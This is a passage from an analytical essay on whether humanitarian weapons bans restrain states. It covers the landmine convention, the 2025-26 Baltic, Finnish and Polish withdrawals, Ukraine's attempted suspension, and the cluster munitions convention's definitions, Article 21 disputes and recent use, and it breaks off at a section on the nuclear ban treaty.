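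Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) connects the 2025 casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. This is reasonable for Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines and 1,891 people were killed or injured. It is less convincing for Syria, where casualties rose by more than half to 1,602. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the Monitor's 2026 edition, who attributes the Syrian increase to people returning home after the war. These people were often hurt by mines that were already in the ground.

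Casualty totals are a poor measure of whether the ban restrains governments, because they depend on where wars take place, how fast mines are cleared and what armed groups build for themselves. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type of device. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better guide to what armies do. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

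### Did the ban cause the restraint?

Two political scientists have made the main scholarly case that it did. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) describes how the campaign shifted the burden of proof. Before the 1990s, armies treated mines as an ordinary weapon, and anyone who objected to them had to justify the objection. Campaigners linked mines to weapons that people already condemned, such as poison gas, and demanded that each government defend its position in public. By the Oslo conference, the governments that wanted to keep mines had to justify keeping them. Price thought states then gave way partly because they were persuaded and partly because they cared about their standing among other states.

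Price mainly explained how the ban came about. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines what happened afterwards, using the landmine convention and the International Criminal Court as its cases. Bower argues that a treaty can change expectations even if the strongest states reject it. Its members agree on definitions, meet regularly and judge conduct by the same standard, and outsiders who deal with them face pressure to meet it too. On this view, it is unsurprising that the United States moved towards the convention's rules without accepting them as law.

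American policy provides some direct evidence for this. In 2022 Biden promised to avoid activities "that would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention", so the policy was worded in terms of a treaty the United States had rejected. The treaty also gave domestic critics something to ask for. The Monitor describes the 2014 policy as following more than two decades of work by Senator Patrick Leahy and American campaigners. The armed forces still valued mines when the White House restricted them that year. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Congress a few months earlier, in March, that they were an important tool.

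The dates fit Bower's argument less well. US forces last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. The export moratorium began in October 1992, the same month six NGOs founded the ICBL, and American production ended in 1997, the year governments adopted the convention. The most durable American restraints were therefore in place before the treaty existed. The early movement against mines may deserve credit for some of them, especially the moratorium, which was Leahy's work. But that is evidence for the influence of domestic campaigning, and the convention can at most have helped keep these restraints in place.

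A second explanation is that mines had become less useful. Campaigners have often said so. In Common Dreams (2010), Zach Hudson of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines reasoned that the United States must already have found alternatives if it had managed without mines for 19 years. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said after the 2025 reversal that the United States faced no threat for which mines were "on balance useful". Latvia's top commander said in January 2024 that more efficient weapons could achieve the same effect, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. These are good reasons to give up mines, but they are also reasons to doubt that stigma had much effect, since an army can stop using a weapon it doesn't need without being ashamed of it.

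Political pressure from the ban probably encouraged some of the research into substitutes that later made mines easier to give up. Clinton made joining the convention conditional on finding alternatives, and Obama ordered another study of them. Even the 2025 rules direct the armed forces to consider systems that they can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it has passed. Such a system might fall outside the convention's definition of an antipersonnel mine, depending on how it detonates.

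The kind of war also matters, because mines are most useful to an army holding a line against a ground attack, and the United States has not had to do that since 1991. In Iraq and Afghanistan it fought insurgents and needed to move its own troops around. Its one known use of antipersonnel mines in those years fits this explanation, since Pentagon records describe special forces protecting themselves while they waited for a helicopter. Clinton, Obama and Biden all exempted Korea, where American officials did fear a ground attack, from their geographic limits on use.

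Changes in US policy provide another test of these explanations. Between 2004 and 2014, and again between 2020 and 2022, American forces were allowed to use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world. Nobody has reported that they did, although they were at war for most of that time. Their conduct was the same under Obama's and Biden's restrictions, so the restrictions themselves did little to reduce use. Either commanders were reluctant to use mines whatever the policy, as Price and Bower would expect, or they had no need for them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in a counterinsurgency. Their predictions would differ only in a war that gave the army a strong reason to lay mines.

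The war in Ukraine gave an army other than the American one a reason to use landmines. Russia laid them on a huge scale. Ukraine used them despite being legally bound not to, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine once Russian infantry tactics made them more valuable. India and Pakistan had also laid mines on a large scale in 2001 and 2002. The usefulness of mines explains these decisions better than stigma does. Stigma may still have delayed the American decision to supply them, which came 33 months after the invasion, but the United States was also slow to send Ukraine several other weapons that no treaty banned.

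### Policy reversals and the difference from a taboo

Stohl described the ban as a "longstanding taboo" when the European withdrawals began. A taboo in the strong sense stops officials from treating a weapon as an option at all. No recent American administration has proposed bringing back chemical weapons, and a defence secretary who did would face opposition from the armed forces, Congress and allies. Mines have never been taboo in that sense in Washington. Democratic presidents have restricted them and Republican presidents have loosened the restrictions, each time without a vote in Congress.

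The 2025 memo shows fairly clearly how much stigma against mines is left. Hegseth calls mines a "force multiplier" and does not mention the Ottawa convention. But he evidently still thought that mines needed a justification, because he repeatedly promises to limit harm to civilians and says that American standards are in some respects stricter than international law requires. That law is the revised CCW protocol of 1996, which the United States helped to write and later joined. American policy has kept the protocol's distinction between "smart" and "dumb" mines through every change of president since Bush, but it has not consistently kept to the convention's total ban.

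The protocol asked the United States to give up much less than the landmine convention did, so the consensus forum did not necessarily produce the better treaty. Self-destructing mines suit a mobile army, which may want to cross the same ground a few days later. Critics dispute that these mines are safe, and the Daily Herald reports warnings from ordnance experts that they often fail. Still, giving up persistent mines is a real limit, and no administration has chosen to reverse it.

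The United States has faced few consequences for reversing the other limits. It decided to arm Ukraine just before the parties met in Cambodia for a review conference, where mine survivors protested (Human Rights Watch, 2025). European governments had strongly criticised the 2020 policy. Neither the protests nor the criticism prevented the next step. The convention's parties have also struggled to respond to breaches and departures by fellow members, and the Monitor calls the public reaction to these "relatively muted".

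Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch worries that the American reversal could now encourage other countries to acquire mines. Despite its changes of policy, she says, the United States had been one of the leaders in stigmatizing their use. Stohl makes a similar argument about the transfers of mines to Ukraine, which came four months before four European governments said they meant to leave the convention. But those governments cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, which would have existed even if Washington had sent no mines.

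## The European withdrawals from the landmine convention in 2025 and 2026

On 27 December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the landmine convention. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson describes these withdrawals as the largest number from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five states had accepted the ban in full, and Finland and Poland had each destroyed more than a million mines under it. Their departure therefore tests more directly than American policy does whether a ban holds once a member decides it needs the weapon.

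### How the five states left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their governments withdraw from the convention. They said in a statement, quoted in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025), that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that leaving would give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

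| State | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | Mid-April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | Early May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | By late June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

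Human Rights Watch called the parliamentary procedures "formal, but rushed". The treaty's rule against leaving in wartime gave the governments a reason to hurry. *Legality and Reality*, a brief by Delval and Rogers for the Estonian think tank ICDS, concludes that the five states left while they could still do so lawfully. These states had watched Ukraine fight a war while bound by the treaty. Estonia's notice cited "exceptional circumstances" arising from Russia's war.

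Other members objected, but mildly, and none of the five withdrawing states reversed its decision. At a meeting in Geneva in June 2025, members discussed the withdrawals for five hours, and a group of African countries led by South Africa asked the five to reconsider. The former Polish president Lech Wałęsa and 100 other Nobel laureates issued a joint warning. By December, Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 parties that had objected. But when the parties met again that month, they expressed only "regret" in their final report and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, which had launched the treaty and now leads NATO's forces in Latvia, regretted the exits but blamed them on Russia.

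### The military case and the replies to it

The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence made the case for withdrawal on the day of the joint recommendation. It described antipersonnel mines as an effective and fairly cheap way to stop infantry on foot and to build a line that holds up an advancing army. It also pointed out that Russia had never joined the convention, had vast stocks of mines and was using them against Ukraine, which had joined. The convention requires a party to give up mines whatever its enemy does, but Russia's conduct mattered a great deal politically. Supporters of bans expect members to influence outsiders, but in this case Russia's conduct led members to leave.

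Doubts about American help may have mattered too. Liang notes that the recommendation came after Washington suggested it might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. A small state unsure when reinforcements will come has more use for anything that delays an invader. Clinton made much the same argument about Korea in 1997.

The governments drew their main evidence from the war in Ukraine. In the summer and autumn of 2022, according to the ICDS brief, Ukrainian forces caught Russian units off guard and retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. General Sergei Surovikin then took command of the Russian operation and ordered a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, with several layers of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. The line played a significant part in blunting Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Mines slowed the attackers even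 where they had clearing equipment. Minefields can also steer an advance into areas that artillery and drones already cover, and each wounded soldier needs others to carry them out.

This is strong evidence that minefields are still useful, but weaker evidence for leaving the convention. The brief's tactical analysis covers all landmines, including the antitank mines that the convention permits. Lithuania announced in May 2025, while still a party, that it would lay antitank mines on its borders with Russia and Belarus (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*). The ban denied Lithuania only antipersonnel mines, which stop soldiers from clearing a path through the antitank mines or walking around them. These may be very useful against an army that attacks on foot, as Russia's had begun to do by late 2024. Still, nobody can say how much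 of the delay in 2023 came from antipersonnel mines and how much from antitank mines, trenches, artillery and drones.

Military opinion in the region was not settled either. In January 2024, Latvia's top commander argued that more efficient weapons could do the same job as mines. Fourteen months later, the Latvian defence minister recommended leaving the convention. The value of announcing a withdrawal may partly explain the change. The ICDS brief argues that declaring the withdrawals publicly helps to deter Russia and complicates its planning, even if no one ever lays a mine. The Lithuanian ministry also spoke of sending "a strategic message".

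The Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines and unexploded bombs, accepted that the five countries had legitimate fears but said that using mines is never acceptable, because they harm civilians indiscriminately during and long after a war. It urged the five to find other means of defence and to keep following the treaty's norms after leaving it. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asked how Latvia could respect humanitarian law while bringing back an indiscriminate weapon. Human Rights Watch noted that local authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War.

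These replies mostly concern the harm mines do to civilians and largely do not address the claim that mines delay an invader. The governments respond that they will keep the mines in storage until fighting starts, which protects civilians in peacetime. It would protect them much less after that, because soldiers laying mines hurriedly under attack will find it harder to mark and record them. Self-deactivating mines would reduce the danger, but the ICDS brief, which is sympathetic to the withdrawals, accepts that they cannot eliminate it because of technical failures.

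### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the convention

Ukraine could not leave the convention as its neighbours had, because it was already at war. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal anyway, and in July the government notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the proposed withdrawal a symbolic move "to gain political cover" for disregarding the ban. Liang reports that in November 2024 Ukraine had repeated its commitment to destroy its Soviet-era mines, of which about 4.3 million remained.

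The convention has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine has to rely on general treaty law. Its foreign ministry argued that when Ukraine signed and ratified the convention, the present circumstances did not exist and nobody could have foreseen them. The ICDS brief interprets this as an appeal to the rule on fundamental changes of circumstance. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia.

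Ukraine's argument for suspending the convention is hard to sustain. Governments made the convention to stop armies from using mines in war, and its parties promised never to use them "under any circumstances". An invasion makes that promise much harder to keep, but it does not change the terms. The other parties rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) also calls the attempt unlawful.

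That view would be hard to enforce. A party that wanted to take Ukraine to court would first have to show that each member owes its obligations to all the others, so that a state can bring a claim even if it has not been harmed itself. The parties instead called on Ukraine to "further engage" within the convention. In June 2026 The Diplomatic Insight still described Ukraine as technically a party that had suspended implementation.

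### Production plans and membership since the exits

Finland has the most detailed plans. It intends to buy one million antipersonnel mines for €100 million, or about €100 each, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). This would roughly replace the stockpile it finished destroying in 2015. As of October 2026, it had not signed any contracts. It aims to sign them by the end of 2027, and expects production in Finland to begin by 2028 and the full order to arrive in the 2030s. About six Finnish companies could make the mines, and the army also wants a production line that could expand quickly in a crisis. Finland has not ruled out buying from abroad.

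Poland is at an earlier stage but may end up with more mines. By July 2026 its army was consulting manufacturers, and Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, wanted to make millions of mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Polish engineers have designed mines that jump into the air and scatter fragments in all directions, and others that go off when someone pulls a line, according to Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland planned to make millions of mines.

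Karolis Aleksa, a Lithuanian deputy defence minister, spoke in 2025 of spending hundreds of millions of euros on antitank mines and at least tens of thousands of antipersonnel mines. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) adds that formal talks on buying or making them were to wait until the withdrawal took effect, and cites a Reuters report that Lithuania and Finland expected to supply Ukraine as well as themselves. Once the two countries had left, the convention would no longer bar them from supplying antipersonnel mines, but it would still forbid Ukraine to accept them.

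There are no reports that any of the five has laid antipersonnel mines since leaving. Finland says it will keep them in warehouses in peacetime. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are building a joint defensive belt, up to 50 kilometres deep in places, along their borders with Russia and Belarus. They have put in bunkers and antitank barriers, but plan to lay antipersonnel mines only during hostilities. Poland has a similar programme, called East Shield.

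No other state had withdrawn by late November 2026, when MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) put the number of parties at 162. The convention had 166 parties before the withdrawals, lost five and gained Lebanon. Ukraine is still a party, and the count of six withdrawals that sometimes appears would be right only if Ukraine had left.

Lebanon joined the convention even though its two neighbours, Israel and Syria, have stayed outside it and Israel fought a war on Lebanese territory in 2024. A hostile border therefore does not always keep a state out. But Lebanon also has many mines to clear and can expect help from other members, a practical benefit that would matter little to Finland or Estonia.

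### Whether members keep a ban under threat

The simplest explanation of the withdrawals is that members keep a ban only while it requires little sacrifice. The geography fits this closely, since all five states border Russia and no member without a Russian border has left. Among NATO members that border Russia, only Norway has stayed. Its border is short and lies in the far north, which reduces the military value of mines. But Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the convention and has been one of its main champions, so it could equally have stayed out of conviction.

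Most of the other members stayed, but few of them expect a land invasion, so their staying is weak evidence either way. The few members that fear a Russian attack or are already fighting one are more relevant, and nearly all of them have left the convention or, in Ukraine's case, violated it.

The timing suggests that the ban held until these governments came to see an attack as a serious possibility and were less sure of outside help. Finland finished destroying its mines in 2015 and Poland in 2016, even though Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and both governments now want to replace those weapons. All five countries were still members three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They may have felt bound by their promise, or they may have thought that NATO would protect them. Either way, they kept to the ban through a considerable rise in the threat, so "costs them little" is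 too strong.

A more hopeful explanation is that the stigma against mines persists and shows in how the five states left, since governments that saw nothing wrong with mines would have had less to explain. They gave notice, waited six months, justified themselves in public and promised to protect civilians. European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities* reports that Finland also promised to keep supporting mine clearance abroad.

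But most of this conduct has other explanations. The convention itself requires the notice and the justification, so following the procedure shows respect for treaty law more than disapproval of mines. The promises to protect civilians largely restate duties that the five states already have under the Geneva Conventions and the 1996 protocol on mines, which still bind them. A sensible army would also keep its mines in storage in peacetime, since a minefield needs guards and endangers people nearby. The support for mine clearance is better evidence of disapproval, because it costs money and no treaty now obliges Finland to provide it, but it does not limit what Finland's own army can do.

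The stigma against landmines is probably real, but it did not stop these governments from withdrawing when they thought the weapon might help them survive. It may still influence which mines they buy, whom they sell them to and how they use them. Evidence of this would be voluntary limits that burden the armed forces, such as paying more for mines that all deactivate themselves, refusing profitable exports, or continuing to publish stockpile figures as members must. If a government bought the cheapest effective mines and sold them freely, it would be hard to argue that much stigma remained.

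The continued membership of states far from Russia fits both explanations, but if one of them left without facing any new threat, military need could not explain it and the stigma would clearly be weakening. If tension with Russia fell and the five rejoined only after their generals had lost interest in mines, that would support the explanation based on military need. If voters or allies instead made them rejoin and destroy new mines that their armies still wanted, that would be strong evidence for stigma.

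The first such evidence may come from Finland's contracts, which it hopes to sign by the end of 2027. The army plans to buy mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or catching a tripwire, although the convention would have let it keep mines that a soldier detonates on command. That choice suggests that Finland is choosing mines for their military usefulness, but the contracts could still require self-destruction or restrict exports.

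## The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it left the landmine convention later that year. Cluster munitions scatter smaller explosives called submunitions, many of which fail to explode when they land and then endanger civilians much as mines do. Armies valued cluster munitions for hitting troops, guns and vehicles spread across a battlefield, and several European armies still had large stocks when negotiations began.

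### How Norway repeated the landmine method

Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 gave campaigners more evidence of the harm these weapons cause. That November, a CCW conference could not agree even to start negotiating a treaty on them, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo instead. Of the 49 states that came in February 2007, 46 declared that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, with 138 states attending in Vienna. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. The convention entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

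The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join the convention. In 2011, CCW members failed to agree on a weaker protocol that the NGOs behind the ban thought would legitimise the weapon. The United States therefore has no treaty limits on which cluster munitions it uses, whereas the CCW's 1996 protocol restricts its mines.

### Which munitions the definition exempts

The hardest question in Dublin was whether to ban all cluster munitions or only unreliable ones. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and other governments wanted exemptions, such as for submunitions that destroy themselves or rarely fail. Campaigners answered with evidence about the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail, but clearance experts found a failure rate of around 10 per cent in Lebanon. The difference made it hard to defend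 a rule based on test results.

Negotiators based the exemption on physical features instead. The draft they brought to Dublin had left a blank for an exemption, so governments that wanted one had to propose and justify it. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008). It exempts a munition that meets all five conditions in the table.

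| Condition | American M26 rocket | American CBU-105 bomb | German SMArt 155 shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (644) | No (40) | Yes (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No | No | Yes |
| Each is designed to detect and attack a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | No | Yes | Yes |
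| Status under the convention | Banned | Banned | Permitted |

The limits on number and weight reduce the area a munition can cover, and the electronic requirements reduce the danger from duds. Article 2 also exempts munitions that release only smoke or flares, and those designed solely for air defence.

Britain had hoped to keep a helicopter rocket with nine submunitions and shells containing M85s. The rocket would have met the limit on the number of submunitions but not the other conditions. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, gave up both weapons on 28 May, two days before the conference adopted the text.

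The convention's limits suited Germany, France and Sweden, whose armies could keep modern shells that seek out armoured vehicles. The CBU-105 works in a similar way but is banned because it releases too many submunitions and they are too light. An American official could fairly call the limits arbitrary, since no scientific finding justifies allowing nine submunitions but not ten. But the bomb's record supports a strict rule. After Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found submunitions that had neither exploded nor self-destructed.

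Myanmar has not joined the convention but has used its definition of cluster munitions to defend itself. When a UN investigator accused Myanmar's army of dropping cluster munitions on civilian areas in 2024, the country's diplomats replied that the weapons did not meet that definition. But according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey, the army has used a locally made type since 2022. The reply suggests that Myanmar's government thought admitting use would harm it, but the attacks continued.

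### Article 21 and the dispute over transit and storage

Members of the landmine convention had to work out for themselves how to fight beside allies that kept the weapon. American allies wanted a clear rule in the cluster munitions convention because they expected to keep operating with US forces. They got Article 21, which allows parties to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that might do things the convention bans. Some governments disliked the idea, and according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, Mali argued against including the article.

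In return, parties must encourage other states to join, tell military partners about their own obligations under the convention, and make their "best efforts" to discourage non-parties from using cluster munitions. A party may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly ask an ally to use them when the choice of munition is entirely the party's own. A Canadian officer could therefore serve in an American-led headquarters during a campaign that involved cluster munitions, but Canada would also have to urge the United States not to use them.

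Governments disagree about whether an ally may store cluster munitions on a party's territory or move them across it. Those that allow it point out that Article 21 applies "notwithstanding" the convention's general prohibitions, which include a ban on assistance. They add that the article forbids a party to stockpile or transfer the weapons "itself", but does not forbid it to host an ally's stocks. Australia wrote this reading into its criminal law in 2012.

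Campaigners reply that Article 21 was meant to protect soldiers in joint operations from prosecution, and that lending a depot or a railway to an ally counts as assistance. A government that does so also can't easily argue that it is discouraging use. The campaigners' reading seems to fit the convention's purpose better, but the wording supports the opposing reading well enough for governments to act on it, and no court has settled the matter.

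The restriction has had some practical effect. According to a release published by Common Dreams (2024), the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom in 2010, though it may still have some in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The removals are good evidence that a ban can affect a non-party through its allies, because American forces had to change where they kept the weapon, even though they did not have to give it up.

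This pressure can fail even in a state that has destroyed its own stocks, as it did in Germany. From July 2023, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from one of its bases there, moving them across German territory.

### Investors and manufacturers

The convention does not mention investment. Campaigners argued that financing a producer also counts as assistance, and some governments agreed. Belgium had already banned such investments in 2007, and by 2023 eleven parties had laws against them, including Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland. The laws have gaps. Dutch rules, for instance, exempt funds that track an index in which producers make up less than 5 per cent. Many banks and pension funds chose to exclude producers themselves, and Norway's government pension fund had sold its shares in the American producer Textron by early 2009.

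Textron made the CBU-105 and was the last American manufacturer of complete cluster munitions. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen, and a month later the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of prohibiting them. Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop production. It cited falling orders and said the "current political environment" made it hard to get approval for foreign sales, on which the weapon depended.

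Textron's reasons for no longer making cluster munitions seem to have had more to do with politics in Washington and weak demand than with divestment, though campaigners often present the decision as a success for divestment. The Pentagon had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007, so Textron needed foreign buyers. Stigma probably contributed, because years of campaigning had made the weapon controversial and members of Congress objected to it in particular. There is less evidence that Textron stopped because it could not raise money.

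South Korea is a clearer example of investor pressure and its limits. The industrial group Hanwha, which many European funds had excluded, moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020 and sold its stake. This solved Hanwha's problem with investors, but South Korean production continued.

American access to the weapon has also recovered. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Israel is making cluster munitions again under a three-year Pentagon contract dating from September 2025, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. The United States also appears to intend to resume its own production. Textron's exit may have made the weapon harder for the United States to obtain for about nine years, but American forces showed little interest in buying more for much of that time.

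### Ukraine and the American transfers

Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the first day of its full-scale invasion. Ukrainian authorities counted 5,974 cases by June 2025, a figure that outsiders cannot check. One Russian missile attack on Sumy in April 2025 killed 35 people. Ukraine has also used cluster munitions, reportedly from March 2022, and does not deny it. At least 41 states have condemned their use in the war.

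In March 2022 the US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, joined the criticism of Russia, saying that cluster munitions had "no place on the battlefield". Sixteen months later, President Biden agreed to send them to Ukraine. He called the decision very difficult and explained that Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells. Officials promised to send only shells with a failure rate of 2.35 per cent or less. Biden bypassed a moratorium restricting cluster munition exports, which Congress has renewed every year since 2009, and his administration announced at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

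Allies that belonged to the convention kept their own commitments but did little to stop Washington. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said Britain was party to a convention that discouraged use. Canada and Spain said they opposed the weapon. The German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister, thought Germany should not stand in the way of the United States. These statements may have met the minimum that Article 21 requires, but none of these governments made its cooperation with Washington depend on the decision, and such mild objections hardly seem like "best efforts".

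Stigma may have delayed the first transfer, since the administration felt it had to justify the shells in a way it did not for ordinary ammunition. The delay ended when Ukraine's shortage became serious.

A larger transfer, from Türkiye to Ukraine, came up in August 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) describes a $256 million package of 70 missiles, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, containing more than 10 million submunitions. The shells were for a type of howitzer that the US Army retired in 1994. The State Department told Congress it was ready to approve the deal and noted that Ukraine already had similar munitions. Congress had until 18 August to block the deal but was in recess, so Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) expected it to go through.

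Bulgarian companies were to help deliver the weapons, according to *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), Handicap International's German summary of the latest Monitor. Bulgaria is a party to the convention. A commercial delivery is harder to defend under Article 21 than a joint operation, so the deal would test whether a party enforces the ban on its own firms when it wants to help the recipient country.

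### Lithuania's exit

Lithuania notified the UN on 6 September 2024 that it was withdrawing from the convention, and it did not attend a meeting of the parties four days later. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first UN General Assembly resolution supporting the convention.

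Lithuania's government gave seven reasons for leaving, including that Russia was using cluster munitions widely against Ukraine and that Lithuania needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools" for deterrence and defence. It also complained that no other state in the region had followed its example and signed. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had all stayed out, so Lithuania had accepted a limit that its closest military partners had not. Their refusal to join gave an early member a reason to leave, whereas supporters of bans hope that early members will bring their neighbours in.

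Lithuania promised to choose advanced munitions that self-destruct and to help clear unexploded ones, which suggests it still wanted to answer the humanitarian objection. But negotiators in Dublin had already decided that self-destruct devices were not a sufficient safeguard, partly because of what happened in Lebanon.

More than 47 states expressed concern or regret over Lithuania's decision to withdraw. The parties asked it to reconsider and offered a dialogue, without success. In a press release, Tamar Gabelnick of the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) blamed the decision for later damage to the landmine convention. The timing is consistent with this, since Lithuania and its three neighbours recommended leaving that treaty 12 days after the withdrawal took effect. The withdrawal may have shown them that leaving would do them little diplomatic harm. But they also faced the same Russian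 threat and might well have left anyway. No other state has withdrawn from the cluster munitions convention.

### Use, production and membership in 2026

The convention had 112 parties and 12 signatories in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Vanuatu was the latest to join, a year earlier. The 42 parties that declared stockpiles have destroyed all of them, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Some of these parties, including Britain, France and the Netherlands, had used the weapons in war. No one has confirmed any use by a party since 2008.

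The trend is worse among states outside the convention. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026. There were also reports that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran that year, but a Monitor researcher quoted in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) could not verify those reports.

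Recorded cluster munition casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to at least 1,063 in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. The totals are not fully comparable because the 2024 figure left out soldiers. But 87 per cent of the 2025 victims whose status was known were civilians, so most of the increase did not come from adding soldiers to the count.

The Monitor's researchers found evidence of new production in China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Poland and Romania belong to NATO, most of whose members have joined the ban. Eighteen states have stopped production for good, and all of them except Argentina are parties to the convention.

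UN votes are a poor guide to what states will do. Thailand and China both supported the annual resolution on the convention in December 2024, and Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia the next July. Support peaked at 148 states in 2023 and was 138 in 2025, when only the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. The United States had abstained until then, and its vote against had no legal effect.

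The Cluster Munition Coalition sees better evidence of a norm in the protests that Israel and Cambodia, both non-parties, made about attacks on them. Governments usually protest when they are attacked, so a protest is weak evidence unless it also leads the victim to renounce the weapon, and neither country has joined the convention. Cambodia has a strong grievance. Heng Ratana, a senior mine-clearance official there, claims that Thai forces scattered 6 to 7 million submunitions across 349 villages. The types he lists include the M85, which Britain gave up in Dublin.

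The coalition also notes no reports of cluster munitions being used in the recent fighting in Sudan and Yemen, and says Syria's new government does not appear to have used them. This is more encouraging, since armies in all three countries had used them before. But the armies may have lacked stocks or aircraft, and in Syria the government that had relied on the weapon fell.

At their review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026, the parties condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). They also agreed on a five-year action plan. In *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026), CEOBS welcomes the plan's stronger commitments on environmental risks during clearance work.

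The parties also had to consider a possible breach by one of their members. Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, and investigators have not confirmed who. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, thinks the weapons may have come from Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports Mali's army. Mali would be responsible even if Russian personnel used them, because a party is accountable for foreign forces it contracts. If an investigation confirms Mali's responsibility, this will be the first known use by a party. Mali had wanted the convention to be stricter about cooperation with non-parties.

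## The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) followed the approach of the landmine and cluster munitions bans (Miall 2021, *Where Next for the TPNW*), but none of the 122 states that adopted it in July 2017 owned a nuclear weapon. Its supporters had a grievance that earlier campaigners lacked, because five nuclear powers had already promised to negotiate disarmament.

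### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

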